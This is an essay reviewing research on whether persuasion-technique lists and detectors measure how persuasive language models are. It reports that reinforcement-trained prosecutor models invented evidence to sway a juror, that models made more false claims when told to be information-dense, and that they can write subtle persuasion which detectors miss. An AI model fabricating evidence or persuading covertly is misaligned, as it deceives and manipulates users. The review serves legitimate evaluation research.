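Even if the false-alarm rate stayed the same, three out of four marks in the health advice would be wrong, and the reported rate would be more than three times the true rate. If medical vocabulary doubled the false alarms, the reported rate would be almost six times the true rate. A model that explains the risks of an illness thoroughly would then score higher than one that leaves them out.

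A higher confidence threshold reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that gives each technique in a sentence a confidence score and highlights the sentence only if the score reaches a threshold set by the user. Jose and colleagues required at least 90% confidence, and their detectors still marked the sugar prices. A higher threshold would also miss more real techniques, perhaps more in one domain than in another.

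Models that detect persuasion techniques in reliable text are not always wrong. In *PCoT* (2025), a study of disinformation detection, five language models found at least one category of persuasion in an average of 92% of disinformation texts and 72% of credible ones. Reliable articles do cite authorities and urge people to act, so many of the detections in credible texts may be correct. Whether or not they are, detecting some persuasion in a text does little to show whether it is disinformation.

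### Overt and subtle persuasion

A detector can wrongly flag a harmless text as persuasive. It can also miss persuasion when a model writes without the usual signals. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* with Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 machine-written texts in English, German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian. The collection labels only whether a text is persuasive, so it can't show which techniques a detector finds or misses.

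The study used human-written texts that annotators had already labelled. The English ones came from news articles, posts by diplomats and government bodies on X, and a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's views. Four language models then produced new versions of each persuasive text by paraphrasing it, making it more subtle, making it more intense, or writing a new persuasive text from a short factual summary.

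The same four models served as detectors without training examples. The table gives their F1 on the English news texts and on the machine-written versions.

| Detector | Human text | Paraphrase | Subtle | Intensified | Written from a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
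| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Averaged over the three English sources, F1 was 9.75% higher than on human text when the models wrote from a summary and 5.33% higher when they intensified the original. Paraphrasing lowered it by 0.67% and subtle rewriting by 20.42%. The other five languages showed the same pattern, with GPT-4.1 Mini scoring between 0.42 and 0.46 on subtle texts in each.

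Machine authorship alone therefore doesn't seem to make persuasion hard to detect. When simply asked for a persuasive text, the models persuaded more obviously than people had. They used many commands, and their intensified rewrites contained more comparatives and superlatives. In the subtle versions, they used "might" more often and preferred plain statements.

F1 understates how much the detectors missed in the subtle texts. Half of each test set consisted of non-persuasive texts, which appear to have stayed the same while the persuasive half changed. If R is the share of persuasive texts that a detector finds and f is the share of non-persuasive texts that it wrongly flags, then

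F1 = 2R / (1 + R + f)

For GPT-4.1 Mini on news, f is at most about 0.23, because with a higher f, R would have to exceed 1 to give the F1 of 0.90 on texts written from a summary. R is therefore roughly 59% to 72% for the human texts but only 25% to 31% for the subtle ones, so the detector missed at least two thirds of the subtle texts.

Most of the drop seems to have come from the detectors rather than from a lack of persuasion in the subtle versions. Trained annotators checked 400 of the English texts, and nearly 98% met the criteria for being persuasive and following the instruction. The sample appears to have covered all four methods, so the figure for subtle texts alone could be lower. The study didn't test whether the subtle texts would change as many minds as the originals.

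Detection also varied by genre among the human-written texts. The detectors scored 0.74 to 0.76 on news and about the same on the diplomatic posts, but only 0.62 to 0.67 on the Reddit arguments. Because half of the texts were persuasive, a program that called every text persuasive would have scored 0.67, and none of the four detectors beat that score on the Reddit arguments. These arguments by ordinary people probably resemble a conversation with a chatbot more closely than news articles do.

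Newer detectors may recognise more of the subtle texts, but newer models may also write more subtly. Based on the estimates for GPT-4.1 Mini, the detector would flag at least 80% of a model's texts if they resembled the open-ended versions, but less than a third if they resembled the subtle versions.

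## Do the lists cover the ways language models persuade?

Even a perfect detector can find only the techniques on its list. If models often persuade by methods the list leaves out, their scores will be too low, and the error will be largest for the models that use those methods most. To judge a list's content validity, we need to know how models try to influence people and then check whether the list has labels for those methods.

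### What models do in everyday conversations

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, studied which techniques models use when nobody has asked them to persuade. They took 40 popular Reddit posts, ten each from forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of hard subjects, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. They then simulated users who replied in one of 15 styles, such as arguing or venting, and had five models write the chatbot's side: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3. They ran each combination of question, style and model twice, once with a prompt that didn't mention persuasion and once with a prompt that told the model to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations.

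Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the replies with a list of 40 techniques that Zeng and colleagues used in 2024 to study how persuasion can make chatbots break their safety rules. Of 7,657 replies written without an instruction to persuade, all but three contained at least one technique. Logical appeal (influencing someone through reasoning) appeared in 68.9% of them, and framing (stressing the positive or negative side of something) in 34.3%. Mental health was the exception, where encouragement was the most common technique, at 53.1% of replies compared with 19.6% overall.

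The researchers also labelled 372 of the most upvoted human comments on the same posts. Only 63.4% contained any technique, and 22.6% contained a logical appeal. People relied on negative emotions and personal testimony more than the models did. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, logical appeal rose to 77.4% of replies and framing rose by 18.4 percentage points. Questions that invite users to examine their own reasons became much rarer.

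These rates are approximate. Two experts first labelled 53 model replies independently. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.847 with all labels pooled but only 0.597 when each technique counted equally, so they agreed well on common techniques and less well on rare ones. Most of the 40 techniques can appear only a few times in 53 replies. Only 58.3% of Gemini's labels on these replies matched a label from either expert. Gemini could also give at most three labels per reply, so it could not label every technique in a reply that used more than three.

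The comparison with people has further weaknesses. The researchers labelled the Reddit comments with a different setting of the model, and an upvoted comment may be a joke or a single line rather than an attempt to answer. Still, the difference in logical appeal is so large that these problems probably don't fully explain it. The models studied all date from 2025 or slightly earlier, so current ones may use a different mix of techniques.

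Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a message can contain a technique without being persuasive, which matters especially for a list as broad as theirs. Logical appeal was most common, at 82.0%, in the forum where people ask for simple explanations. One question there was why so many people now have trouble with gluten. A chatbot that answers it step by step is reasoning, but it may not be trying to change anyone's mind. So besides leaving out ways of persuading, a list can also wrongly count ordinary explanation as persuasion.

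### Techniques without a counterpart

The 40 techniques can be compared with the 23 in SemEval-2023 using their definitions. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) lists the 40 in slightly adapted form, with "exploiting weakness" split into three. Matching is a matter of judgement, but even on a generous reading, only about a third of the 40 have at least a partial counterpart among the 23. The table shows the most important cases.

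| Technique in the audit | Nearest SemEval-2023 technique |
|---|---|
| Logical appeal | None |
| Evidence-based persuasion (data, statistics and facts) | None |
| Framing | None, unless it exaggerates or minimises |
| Reflective thinking (helping people examine their reasons) | None |
| Encouragement, affirmation, compliments | None |
| Storytelling, testimony from non-experts | None |
| A small request that prepares the way for a larger one | None |
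| False information | None |
| Positive emotion appeal | Loaded language, in part |
| Negative emotion appeal | Appeal to fear, in part |
| Shared values | Appeal to values, in part |
| Expert or authority endorsement | Appeal to authority |
| Social proof (what most people do) | Appeal to popularity |
| Time pressure | Appeal to time |

The six most common techniques in the audit were logical appeal, framing, reflective thinking, encouragement, evidence-based persuasion and positive emotion appeal. Only the last has even a loose counterpart. A developer who scored the same conversations with the SemEval list would miss most of what Poungpeth and colleagues found, including some differences between models. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 used evidence-based persuasion 8 percentage points more often than the average across all models, while Qwen3 relied more on encouragement and affirmation.

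The SemEval lists have no label for sound reasoning or accurate evidence because researchers designed them to find faulty or loaded rhetoric in the news, such as false dilemmas and slippery slopes. Piskorski and colleagues tell annotators that merely giving a source is not an appeal to authority, and that some articles contain no techniques. Their guidelines include an "Other" category for passages that seem persuasive but fit no definition. An annotator could in principle put convincing statistics there, but the category has no strict rules, so two annotators would probably use it very differently, and counting those passages wouldn't show how a model was trying to persuade.

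Each list leaves out techniques that the other includes. The audit's list has no labels for name-calling, whataboutism or false dilemmas, so a model that insulted the user's opponents would score lower on it than on the SemEval list.

An earlier experiment shows how much a technique profile can leave out. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans to imagine being a mayor dividing money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They discussed their plans with GPT-3.5, which the researchers had secretly instructed to lean liberal, lean conservative or stay neutral. Participants tended to move money in the direction of the model's bias. For instance, Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more.

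GPT-4 then labelled the conversations with the SemEval-2023 techniques. The mix of techniques did not differ significantly between the three versions (p = 0.07), though this is close to the usual threshold and a larger study might find a difference. The versions clearly differed in which aspects of the budget they emphasized, such as fairness or security (p ≤ 0.001). The experiment doesn't prove that the choice of aspects caused the shifts, but a developer who looked only at techniques would have had little sign that the three versions were steering people towards different budgets.

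Lists from other traditions do cover reasoning. *Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Models for Predicting Persuasive Strategies in Good-faith Textual Requests* (2021) groups strategies from social psychology into eight categories. Three of these (credibility, evidence and impact) require readers to judge information on its merits. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) uses a list of 41 strategies for conversations about giving to charity. A language model found "rational appeal" in 8.8% of the conversation turns and "fear appeal" in 0.7%. Annotators can therefore label the use of evidence, even though the propaganda lists have no label for it.

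### A list drawn from fact-checked claims

One way to avoid gaps is to start from the texts instead of an existing list. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) started from 214,646 claims that 236 organisations had fact-checked between January 2019 and April 2024. The claims were in 51 languages and covered politics, health, war, science and other subjects.

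GPT-4o read each claim in its original language and described up to five persuasive tactics in its own words, with reasons. This produced about 28,000 different descriptions, which two researchers compared and merged into 48 strategies. The most common were emotional appeal (64.7% of claims), appeal to authority (50.2%), appeal to fear (30.0%), false attribution (23.7%) and cherry-picking (20.4%). False attribution means citing a reputable source for something false or misleading.

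Guo and colleagues then compared their list with the 23 SemEval techniques. They found a direct match for 13, a partial match for seven, and no match for appeal to hypocrisy, red herring and conversation killer. Two very different methods produced many of the same techniques, which is reassuring, but counting all 20 as matches somewhat overstates the overlap. The partial matches include loaded language and name-calling, the two most common labels in the 2019 news corpus. Some of the direct matches are also debatable. For example, they pair casting doubt with "appeal to suspicion", which they define as hinting at hidden motives or conspiracies. Someone who asks whether a candidate has enough experience is casting doubt without hinting at either.

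The most useful additions in the new list concern evidence. They include labels for fabrication, misleading statistics, missing context, false attribution, and imitating the look of evidence, such as using scientific jargon to seem credible. A language model can easily produce all of these, since an invented percentage reads just like a real one.

The list still has no label for accurate evidence or sound reasoning. Fact-checkers had rated only 4.3% of the claims true, so the collection contained little honest persuasion. The closest label is "specificity", but it is defined as giving details "to create the impression of thorough research and accuracy". An annotator who applied it to a correct and detailed answer would be treating its main strength as a trick.

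The list also lacks techniques that depend on conversation. Guo and colleagues suggest that reciprocity, the tendency to return favours, didn't appear because they studied single claims rather than exchanges between people. That probably also explains why the list has nothing like encouragement or reflective thinking, two of the techniques that models used most in the audit.

Some of the new labels, such as cherry-picking and fabrication, also require knowledge from outside the text, as does card stacking, which the 2019 list left out. GPT-4o's tactics led to the fabrication label for only 1.2% of the claims, although fact-checkers had rated 76.3% of them false. Many false claims are honest mistakes or distortions rather than inventions, but the gap suggests that a developer shouldn't use the label in place of fact-checking.

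### One health question, two answers

Suppose someone who has failed to give up smoking several times asks a chatbot whether it is worth trying again. Here is a dramatic answer:

> Every cigarette is another nail in your coffin. Do you want your children to grow up visiting a grave? Don't give those tobacco poisoners another penny. Everyone is giving up, so you should too. Now is the time to act, because either you stop today or you never will.

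And here is a factual one, with figures from an example in Poungpeth and colleagues' labelling instructions:

> Smoking causes nearly 480,000 deaths a year in the United States, or about 1,300 a day. Between 80% and 90% of lung cancer deaths are linked to cigarettes. Smoking also causes heart disease and strokes. Nicotine patches and gum ease cravings while you break the habit. They supply a lower dose of nicotine without the other harmful chemicals in smoke. Quitting lowers your risk over time, no matter how many times you have tried before.

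With the SemEval-2023 list, an annotator could label the dramatic answer like this:

| Sentence | Span | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "another nail in your coffin" | Loaded language |
| 2 | the whole sentence | Appeal to fear, prejudice |
| 3 | "tobacco poisoners" | Name calling or labelling |
| 4 | the whole sentence | Appeal to popularity |
| 5 | "Now is the time to act" | Appeal to time |
| 5 | "either you stop today or you never will" | False dilemma or no choice |

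All five sentences contain a technique, so the technique rate is 100%. The factual answer would probably score zero. Its first two sentences mention deaths as reasons to stop, which an annotator might read as an appeal to fear. But Piskorski and colleagues say that frightening words alone are not enough for that label, and annotators leave doubtful passages unmarked.

The other two lists give different results:

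| List | Dramatic answer | Factual answer |
|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2023 (23 techniques) | 6 labels | 0 labels |
| The audit's list (40 techniques, at most 3 labels) | 3 labels | 3 labels |
| Guo and colleagues' list (48 strategies, at most 5 labels) | 5 labels | 0 or 1 label |

On the audit's list, the dramatic answer contains a negative emotion appeal, social proof and time pressure. The factual answer contains evidence-based persuasion and a logical appeal, because the labelling instructions give those labels to nearly the same statistics and the same explanation of nicotine patches. Its last sentence would probably count as framing, because the instructions label a similar sentence that way. The list has no label for the insult to the tobacco companies.

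On Guo and colleagues' list, the dramatic answer gets five labels, the maximum: emotional appeal, appeal to fear, bandwagon effect, urgency and false dichotomy. The factual answer gets one label, specificity, if the annotator thinks its figures qualify.

Depending on the list, the dramatic answer either scores much higher than the factual one or ties with it. None of the scores measures which answer would do more to make a smoker quit. A developer using the SemEval list would record no persuasion in the factual answer, even though it makes about eight checkable claims. Experiments have linked a higher number of such claims, or information density, to greater persuasion.

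The score could also give developers a bad incentive. If they trained a chatbot to use fewer SemEval techniques, it might replace the dramatic answer with the factual one. They could then report that the model had become less persuasive when it might have become more persuasive.

### If the aim is to measure manipulation

A developer worried only about manipulation could reply that the missing labels don't matter. Giving a smoker accurate figures is rational persuasion, and a safety score shouldn't rise when a chatbot gives better health advice. On this view, the factual answer should score zero, and the audit's list is too broad because it gives that answer as many labels as the dramatic one.

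This is a good defence of a narrow list, as long as the developer calls the result a measure of manipulation rather than persuasiveness. It is a weaker defence of the SemEval list, which suits that purpose poorly because it also counts appeals to genuine experts and warranted warnings, and has no label for made-up evidence. If the factual answer gave the number of deaths as 4.8 million instead of 480,000, it would badly mislead the smoker but still score zero, because annotators don't check facts.

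Wei and colleagues found that training models to persuade can make made-up evidence common. They used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen3 models as prosecutors in games based on historical London trials. Each prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence and had three rounds to convince another model, the juror, that the defendant was guilty. During training, prosecutors were rewarded mainly for how far they moved the juror's belief towards conviction. When the juror was hard to convince, the prosecutors invented about one claim per game before training and more than six afterwards.

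The experiment shows that a model trained to persuade may learn a form of manipulation that can't be recorded with the SemEval list. It doesn't show that people would have believed the inventions, because the juror was a language model. Wei and colleagues could count the inventions because they knew what evidence each prosecutor had. To count inventions in an ordinary conversation, a developer would need to check the model's claims against reliable sources.

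To measure manipulation themselves, they started with a broad list of strategies and sorted it. They classed 31 strategies as acceptable, including logical appeal and evidence-based persuasion, and 11 as distortive or coercive, including false information, threats and impersonating an authority. With this split, a developer could report one figure for honest evidence and another for manipulation.

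Researchers still disagree about where acceptable persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Wei and colleagues classify time pressure and appeals to negative emotions as acceptable, whereas Google DeepMind's researchers treat false urgency as a manipulative cue. Both choices are defensible, since a chatbot that says "You must decide today" is giving useful information if a clinic's enrolment really closes tonight, but is manipulating the user if it invented the deadline.

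## Do messages with more techniques change more minds?

A list of techniques could cover everything models do and still be a poor guide to their persuasiveness if those techniques didn't change minds. The largest experiment on persuasion by language models can't show whether propaganda techniques change minds, because it tested broad strategies instead. But it did find an alternative measure of persuasiveness to compare with any technique score, a simple count of factual claims.

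### Eight prompts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Most participants talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. These participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation. The newest models tested were GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, so today's models may have larger effects.

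Each conversation used one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The table shows Hackenburg and colleagues' estimates of how many more or fewer points each prompt moved opinion, compared with the basic prompt. It also shows the information density in the third experiment, which is the number of fact-checkable claims the models made per conversation.

| Prompt | Instruction to the model | Effect, all experiments | Effect, third experiment | Claims, third experiment |
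|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and pieces of evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mega | Use any or none of the other strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine rhetorical elements from UK parliamentary debates | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and stories | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
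| Moral reframing | Link the position to the person's own values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Compared with the control group, the information prompt moved opinion by 10.60 points, and the basic prompt, which just told the model to be persuasive, moved it by 8.34. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which both come from research on political persuasion, did worse than the basic prompt.

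The prompts were assigned at random, so they caused these differences, but the strategies themselves may not have, since a prompt can change many things about a conversation. Deep canvassing, for example, starts with questions and listening, which leaves less of a ten-turn conversation for arguments. The researchers also note that storytelling and deep canvassing may work better when people use them than when chatbots do, perhaps because people find chatbots less empathic.

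The models seem to have followed their instructions. GPT-4o rated how strongly each strategy was present in 1,000 of the conversations, and for every prompt the requested strategy received the highest rating. No human raters checked these scores, and the researchers advise readers not to rely on them too heavily.

### More claims, more persuasion?

GPT-4o also counted the claims in every conversation. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with the average count of two professional fact-checkers. Across the eight prompts, information density correlated at 0.77 with participants' final opinions, and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion.

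The 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.09 to 0.99. It is so wide because the estimate rests on only eight prompts, however many people took part. There is probably some relationship, but it could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect.

The researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims. A model told to present evidence may also write longer, more specific or more confident replies, and any of these could persuade people. To isolate the effect of the claims, researchers would have to keep the strategy the same and set the number of claims directly.

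Several results don't fit a simple rule that more claims persuade more. In the third experiment, the models made almost eight more claims per conversation with the norms prompt than with the basic one. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims should have added 2.3 points of persuasion, but the norms prompt moved opinion by 0.91 points less.

A comparison of two models matters more to developers. With prompts other than the information prompt, Grok-3 made about ten more claims per conversation than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The rule predicts that Grok-3 would be three points more persuasive, but the difference was 0.49 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

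Persuasion can also rise by more than the added claims would predict. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a program to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then had it choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With two open Llama models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims, which would account for about 0.35 points under the same rule. Better-chosen claims, clearer wording or some of the techniques on the propaganda lists could explain the rest.

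Information density is therefore a useful but incomplete predictor. The researchers estimate that it explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions they tested, and 75% among models trained for conversation by their own developers.

The correlation rose to 0.90, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.00, when participants' agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot" replaced the claim count in the analysis. This makes it less likely that the result comes from a quirk in how GPT-4o counts claims. But participants answered after the conversation, and someone who has just changed their mind may be more inclined to say they learned something.

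The claims don't have to be true. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. But the inaccurate claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Llama 3.1 405B persuaded people slightly less when told to use made-up information than with the ordinary information prompt, although the difference could easily be due to chance. This was a weak test of fabrication, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

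### Strategies are not propaganda labels

None of the eight prompts asked for loaded language, name-calling or a false dilemma. The norms prompt loosely resembles appeal to popularity, and the moral reframing prompt loosely resembles appeal to values. A model can appeal to someone's sense of fairness throughout a conversation, but an annotator might mark this only once or twice.

The debate prompt comes closest to a technique list, since it tells the model to combine several rhetorical elements. It outperformed the basic prompt by 1.26 points. But it also raised the number of claims from 4.3 to 12.8 in the third experiment, so either the rhetoric or the added information could explain the gain.

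A more direct test would be to run a technique detector on the conversations, calculate a technique rate for each combination of model and prompt, and check whether that rate predicts persuasive effect among combinations with similar numbers of claims. Someone with access to the raw conversations would have to do this, because Hackenburg and colleagues have not made them public, to protect participants' privacy. Even a clear result would only be a correlation, for the same reason as with the claims.

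### Changing the technique but not the content

To show that a technique itself persuades, an experiment has to add or remove it while leaving everything else the same. Suppose a council wants people to buy flood insurance. Its leaflet can include a statistic (one in six local homes has flooded in the past ten years), an appeal to fear ("Imagine your children on the stairs as the water rises"), both or neither. The council sends each version to a random group and measures how far it raises people's intention to buy. The results might look like this:

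| | Without the appeal to fear | With the appeal to fear |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the statistic** | 2 points | 3 points |
| **With the statistic** | 6 points | 7 points |

In these invented results, the appeal to fear adds one point whether or not the leaflet has the statistic. Someone who compared only the full leaflet with the plain one would find a five-point difference and might attribute all of it to the appeal to fear.

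A technique's effect is harder to isolate in real arguments. An attack on an opponent's character and an appeal to expertise usually make different points, so one may persuade better because its point is better. To address this, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2022), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, tested many arguments for and against proposals on a range of UK issues. The arguments used common rhetorical elements such as metaphor, personal attacks, appeals to expertise and moral appeals. When many arguments share an element, one unusually good argument has less influence on that element's average persuasiveness.

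The average differences between the rhetorical elements were modest. If the same is true of propaganda techniques, knowing which ones a model uses would reveal little about how persuasive it is. But Blumenau and Lauderdale compared the elements only with one another, so all of them could still persuade better than an argument with no rhetorical element. In that case, counting the techniques a model uses might be informative even if knowing which ones it uses were not.

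Some techniques may weaken the speaker's own case. People who notice a straw man, which misrepresents an opponent's position, may find the speaker less trustworthy and reasonable. A total that adds a point for every straw man would then rise as the message became less persuasive.

### Forty-one techniques and fourteen AI judges

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested many techniques on the same material, but on AI models rather than people. Each of 14 models looked at an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers changed only the explanation that came with the answer.

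Some explanations were plain justifications. Others used one of 41 persuasion techniques. Forty came from the list that Poungpeth and colleagues used to audit chatbots, and the other, packing in information, was based on Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Three models, two of which were also judges, rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for how much persuasive rhetoric it contained.

Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers. Persuasive explanations lowered this rate by 12.5 percentage points on average, so they misled the judges no more than a plain justification, which lowered it by 12.7 points.

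Across the 41 techniques, the correlation between the rated amount of rhetoric and the fall in rejections was 0.00. Threats were rated highest for rhetoric and packed-in information lowest, but when the model writing the explanation could see the image, threats lowered rejections by 15.2 points and packed-in information by 14.4.

With only 41 techniques, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.3. The average ratings also ranged only from about 1.8 to 3.0, so very strong rhetoric might have a different effect. Because each explanation used a single technique, the experiment didn't test whether combining several would mislead the judges more.

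Cai and colleagues also tried explanations that gave no specific reasons for the answer. These made the judges slightly more likely to reject answers, which suggests that the judges were responding to relevant reasons and not just to the presence of an explanation. The 14 judges agreed little about which techniques were most misleading (about 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so no single ranking of techniques by strength would work well even for these models.

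It is uncertain how far this result applies to people, since a threat may frighten a person but has no consequences for a model checking a chart. The result is more relevant to developers who use a model as a stand-in for human readers, because they can't assume that more rhetoric will make a text more convincing to the model.

### Predicting belief change from labels

Researchers can also label past conversations and check which labels go with larger changes in belief. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". Participants rated their belief before the conversation, after each of the model's messages and at the end. Another model scored each message from 0 to 2 for its use of logic, emotion and authority.

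The researchers then fitted a regression, which estimates how each of the three scores relates to belief change with the other two and the person's initial belief held constant. In their main group of 32 people, messages that relied more on authority were associated with smaller belief changes (p = 0.048). Logic and emotion had no clear relationship with belief change. The same pattern appeared in a larger set of 750 debates from an earlier study (p = 0.031 for authority).

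Neither p-value is strong evidence alone. If none of the three scores had any relationship with belief change, at least one would still pass the usual threshold by chance about 14% of the time. Results in the same direction from two separate datasets are more convincing.

Still, Moore and colleagues did not randomise the rhetoric GPT-5 used. GPT-5 may have cited experts more often when a participant was resisting, in which case the resistance would explain both the appeals to authority and the small change in belief. Participants rated their belief after every message, so the researchers could check whether the appeals came before or after a participant's belief stopped changing.

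Emotional appeal looks more promising in another of their analyses, which sorted 84 participants into two groups. Participants in the first group barely changed their minds, while those in the second changed their beliefs a lot early on and then partly reverted. Messages with more emotional appeal were associated with the second group. Measuring belief only at the end of the conversation could miss part of such an effect.

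*A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling* (2025) provides the best support for using labels as predictors. A program predicted a text's persuasiveness better when labels for its rhetorical strategies were added to the program's other information. The strategies themselves may not be what persuades, because skilled writers may prefer certain strategies and also choose better arguments. The strategies also include reasoned argument, which the propaganda lists mostly leave out, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to a count of loaded language and name-calling. Google DeepMind's researchers counted manipulative cues and found no consistent link with changes in belief or behaviour.

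### Feeling persuaded

Some techniques may affect how persuasive a conversation feels without affecting opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. They told the model to defend one of these positions or gave it no position to defend. A control group recorded their own views instead of talking to the model. All 616 participants rated their opinion before and after on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far).

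Gemini 2.5 Pro then labelled the conversations for six rhetorical techniques and for sycophancy, defined here as protecting the user's feelings and opinions so much that the model never really challenges them. Participants rated sycophantic conversations as more persuasive, but their opinions changed no more after these conversations than after others.

The researchers observed sycophancy rather than assigning it, so it may not have caused the higher ratings. Someone who argues pleasantly might both receive more flattery and give better ratings. The finding about opinions is also imprecise. About nine in ten conversations were sycophantic, leaving few to compare them with, and the 95% interval for the difference in opinion runs from about −0.5 to +0.4 points. The model's largest effect on opinion was 0.96 points, so sycophancy could have had an effect about half that size.

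The six techniques allow a rough test of whether messages that use more of them are more persuasive. The table compares the two conditions in which GPT-4o had a position to defend.

| | "Not far enough" | "Too far" |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the model's position, compared with the control group | 0.96 points | 0.38 points |
| Conversations with new evidence | 98% | 88% |
| Conversations with hedging (cautious or softened language) | At most 66% | 89% |
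| Conversations with pivoting (evading an argument by changing the subject) | At most 27% | 55% |
| Conversations in which the model addressed the user's own reasons | 85% | 52% |

Leading questions were also more common in the "too far" condition, while the remaining two techniques, praise and reframing, appeared in nearly every conversation. GPT-4o used a wider range of techniques when it argued that feminism had gone too far, but it moved opinions less than half as much as in the other condition. Scoring the two conditions by the number of different techniques would therefore have ranked the less persuasive one higher.

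The conditions differed in more than their techniques, so this doesn't prove that hedging or pivoting weakened the argument. Frantzi and colleagues suggest that widely accepted arguments for the "too far" position may be scarcer, and that GPT-4o may lean towards the other side. A model may use more techniques when it has few good arguments. If this is common, a high technique rate could be a sign that the model is struggling to persuade.

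### Evidence in favour of techniques

Other results suggest that techniques help. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o write 2,000 false claims about recent events, some without guidance and some guided by their research on which strategies misinformation uses and combines. A second model simulated 100 US adults and rated how believable each claim was on a seven-point scale. Claims written without guidance averaged 2.68, while those guided by common combinations of strategies averaged 2.94.

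This is closer to a test of techniques than most of the evidence, because the researchers deliberately changed the guidance. But the difference is small, and all the readers were simulated. The guidance may also have changed the content of the claims, not only their presentation. False claims that had actually circulated about the same events still scored higher, averaging 3.13. Guo and colleagues note that their study didn't isolate the effect of any single strategy on belief.

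They also found that the effect could depend on whether readers recognise a strategy. When they briefed the simulated readers on how misinformation persuades, and reminded them that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false, average ratings fell by 0.60 points, more than twice what the guidance had added. In a separate experiment with real people, the same briefing lowered belief in false claims by 0.23 points, but this result was exploratory and only just statistically significant. A technique that works on some readers may therefore fail on those who have learned to spot it.

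The appeal to fear is the best-tested technique on the lists. Psychologists have studied it in many experiments, mostly on health. Meta-analyses, which pool their results, find that on average it changes attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction. This is good evidence that at least one listed technique can persuade people.

The average effect of including a fear appeal gives only limited support for counting such appeals. Part of the effect may come from information, because a message that frightens people about a disease usually also explains that it is serious, and often how to avoid it. The average effect also doesn't show that five appeals work better than one, which a technique rate assumes. Readers may stop taking a message seriously when every sentence is a warning.

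The GPT-3 experiment by Goldstein and colleagues showed that machine-written propaganda can persuade too. But the control group read no article on the subject, so the result combines the effects of the propaganda techniques, the article's claims, and hearing one side of an argument.

Researchers could separate these effects with existing materials. Jose and colleagues produced neutral and propagandistic articles based on the same main claims. If one random group read the neutral versions and another read the propaganda, any difference in their opinions would be a much better estimate of what the techniques add. They would first need to check that both versions contain the same facts, since a model prompted to write propaganda may also make up new claims.

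## Does a technique work equally well in every domain?

The council could learn from its flood leaflet experiment how well an appeal to fear sells flood insurance, but not whether the same appeal sells pensions or vaccines. Anyone who uses technique scores to compare domains assumes that a technique works equally well in all of them.

### One model in three domains

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, with 3,603 people on public policy, 3,309 on finance and 3,189 on health. The participants lived in the UK, the US and India. Each gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and gave an opinion again. They then had two chances to act on it:

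- **Public policy:** Participants considered a national proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. They could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group.
- **Finance:** They divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake an extra bonus on their choice.
- **Health:** They chose between two supplements, one stronger and one with fewer risks. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

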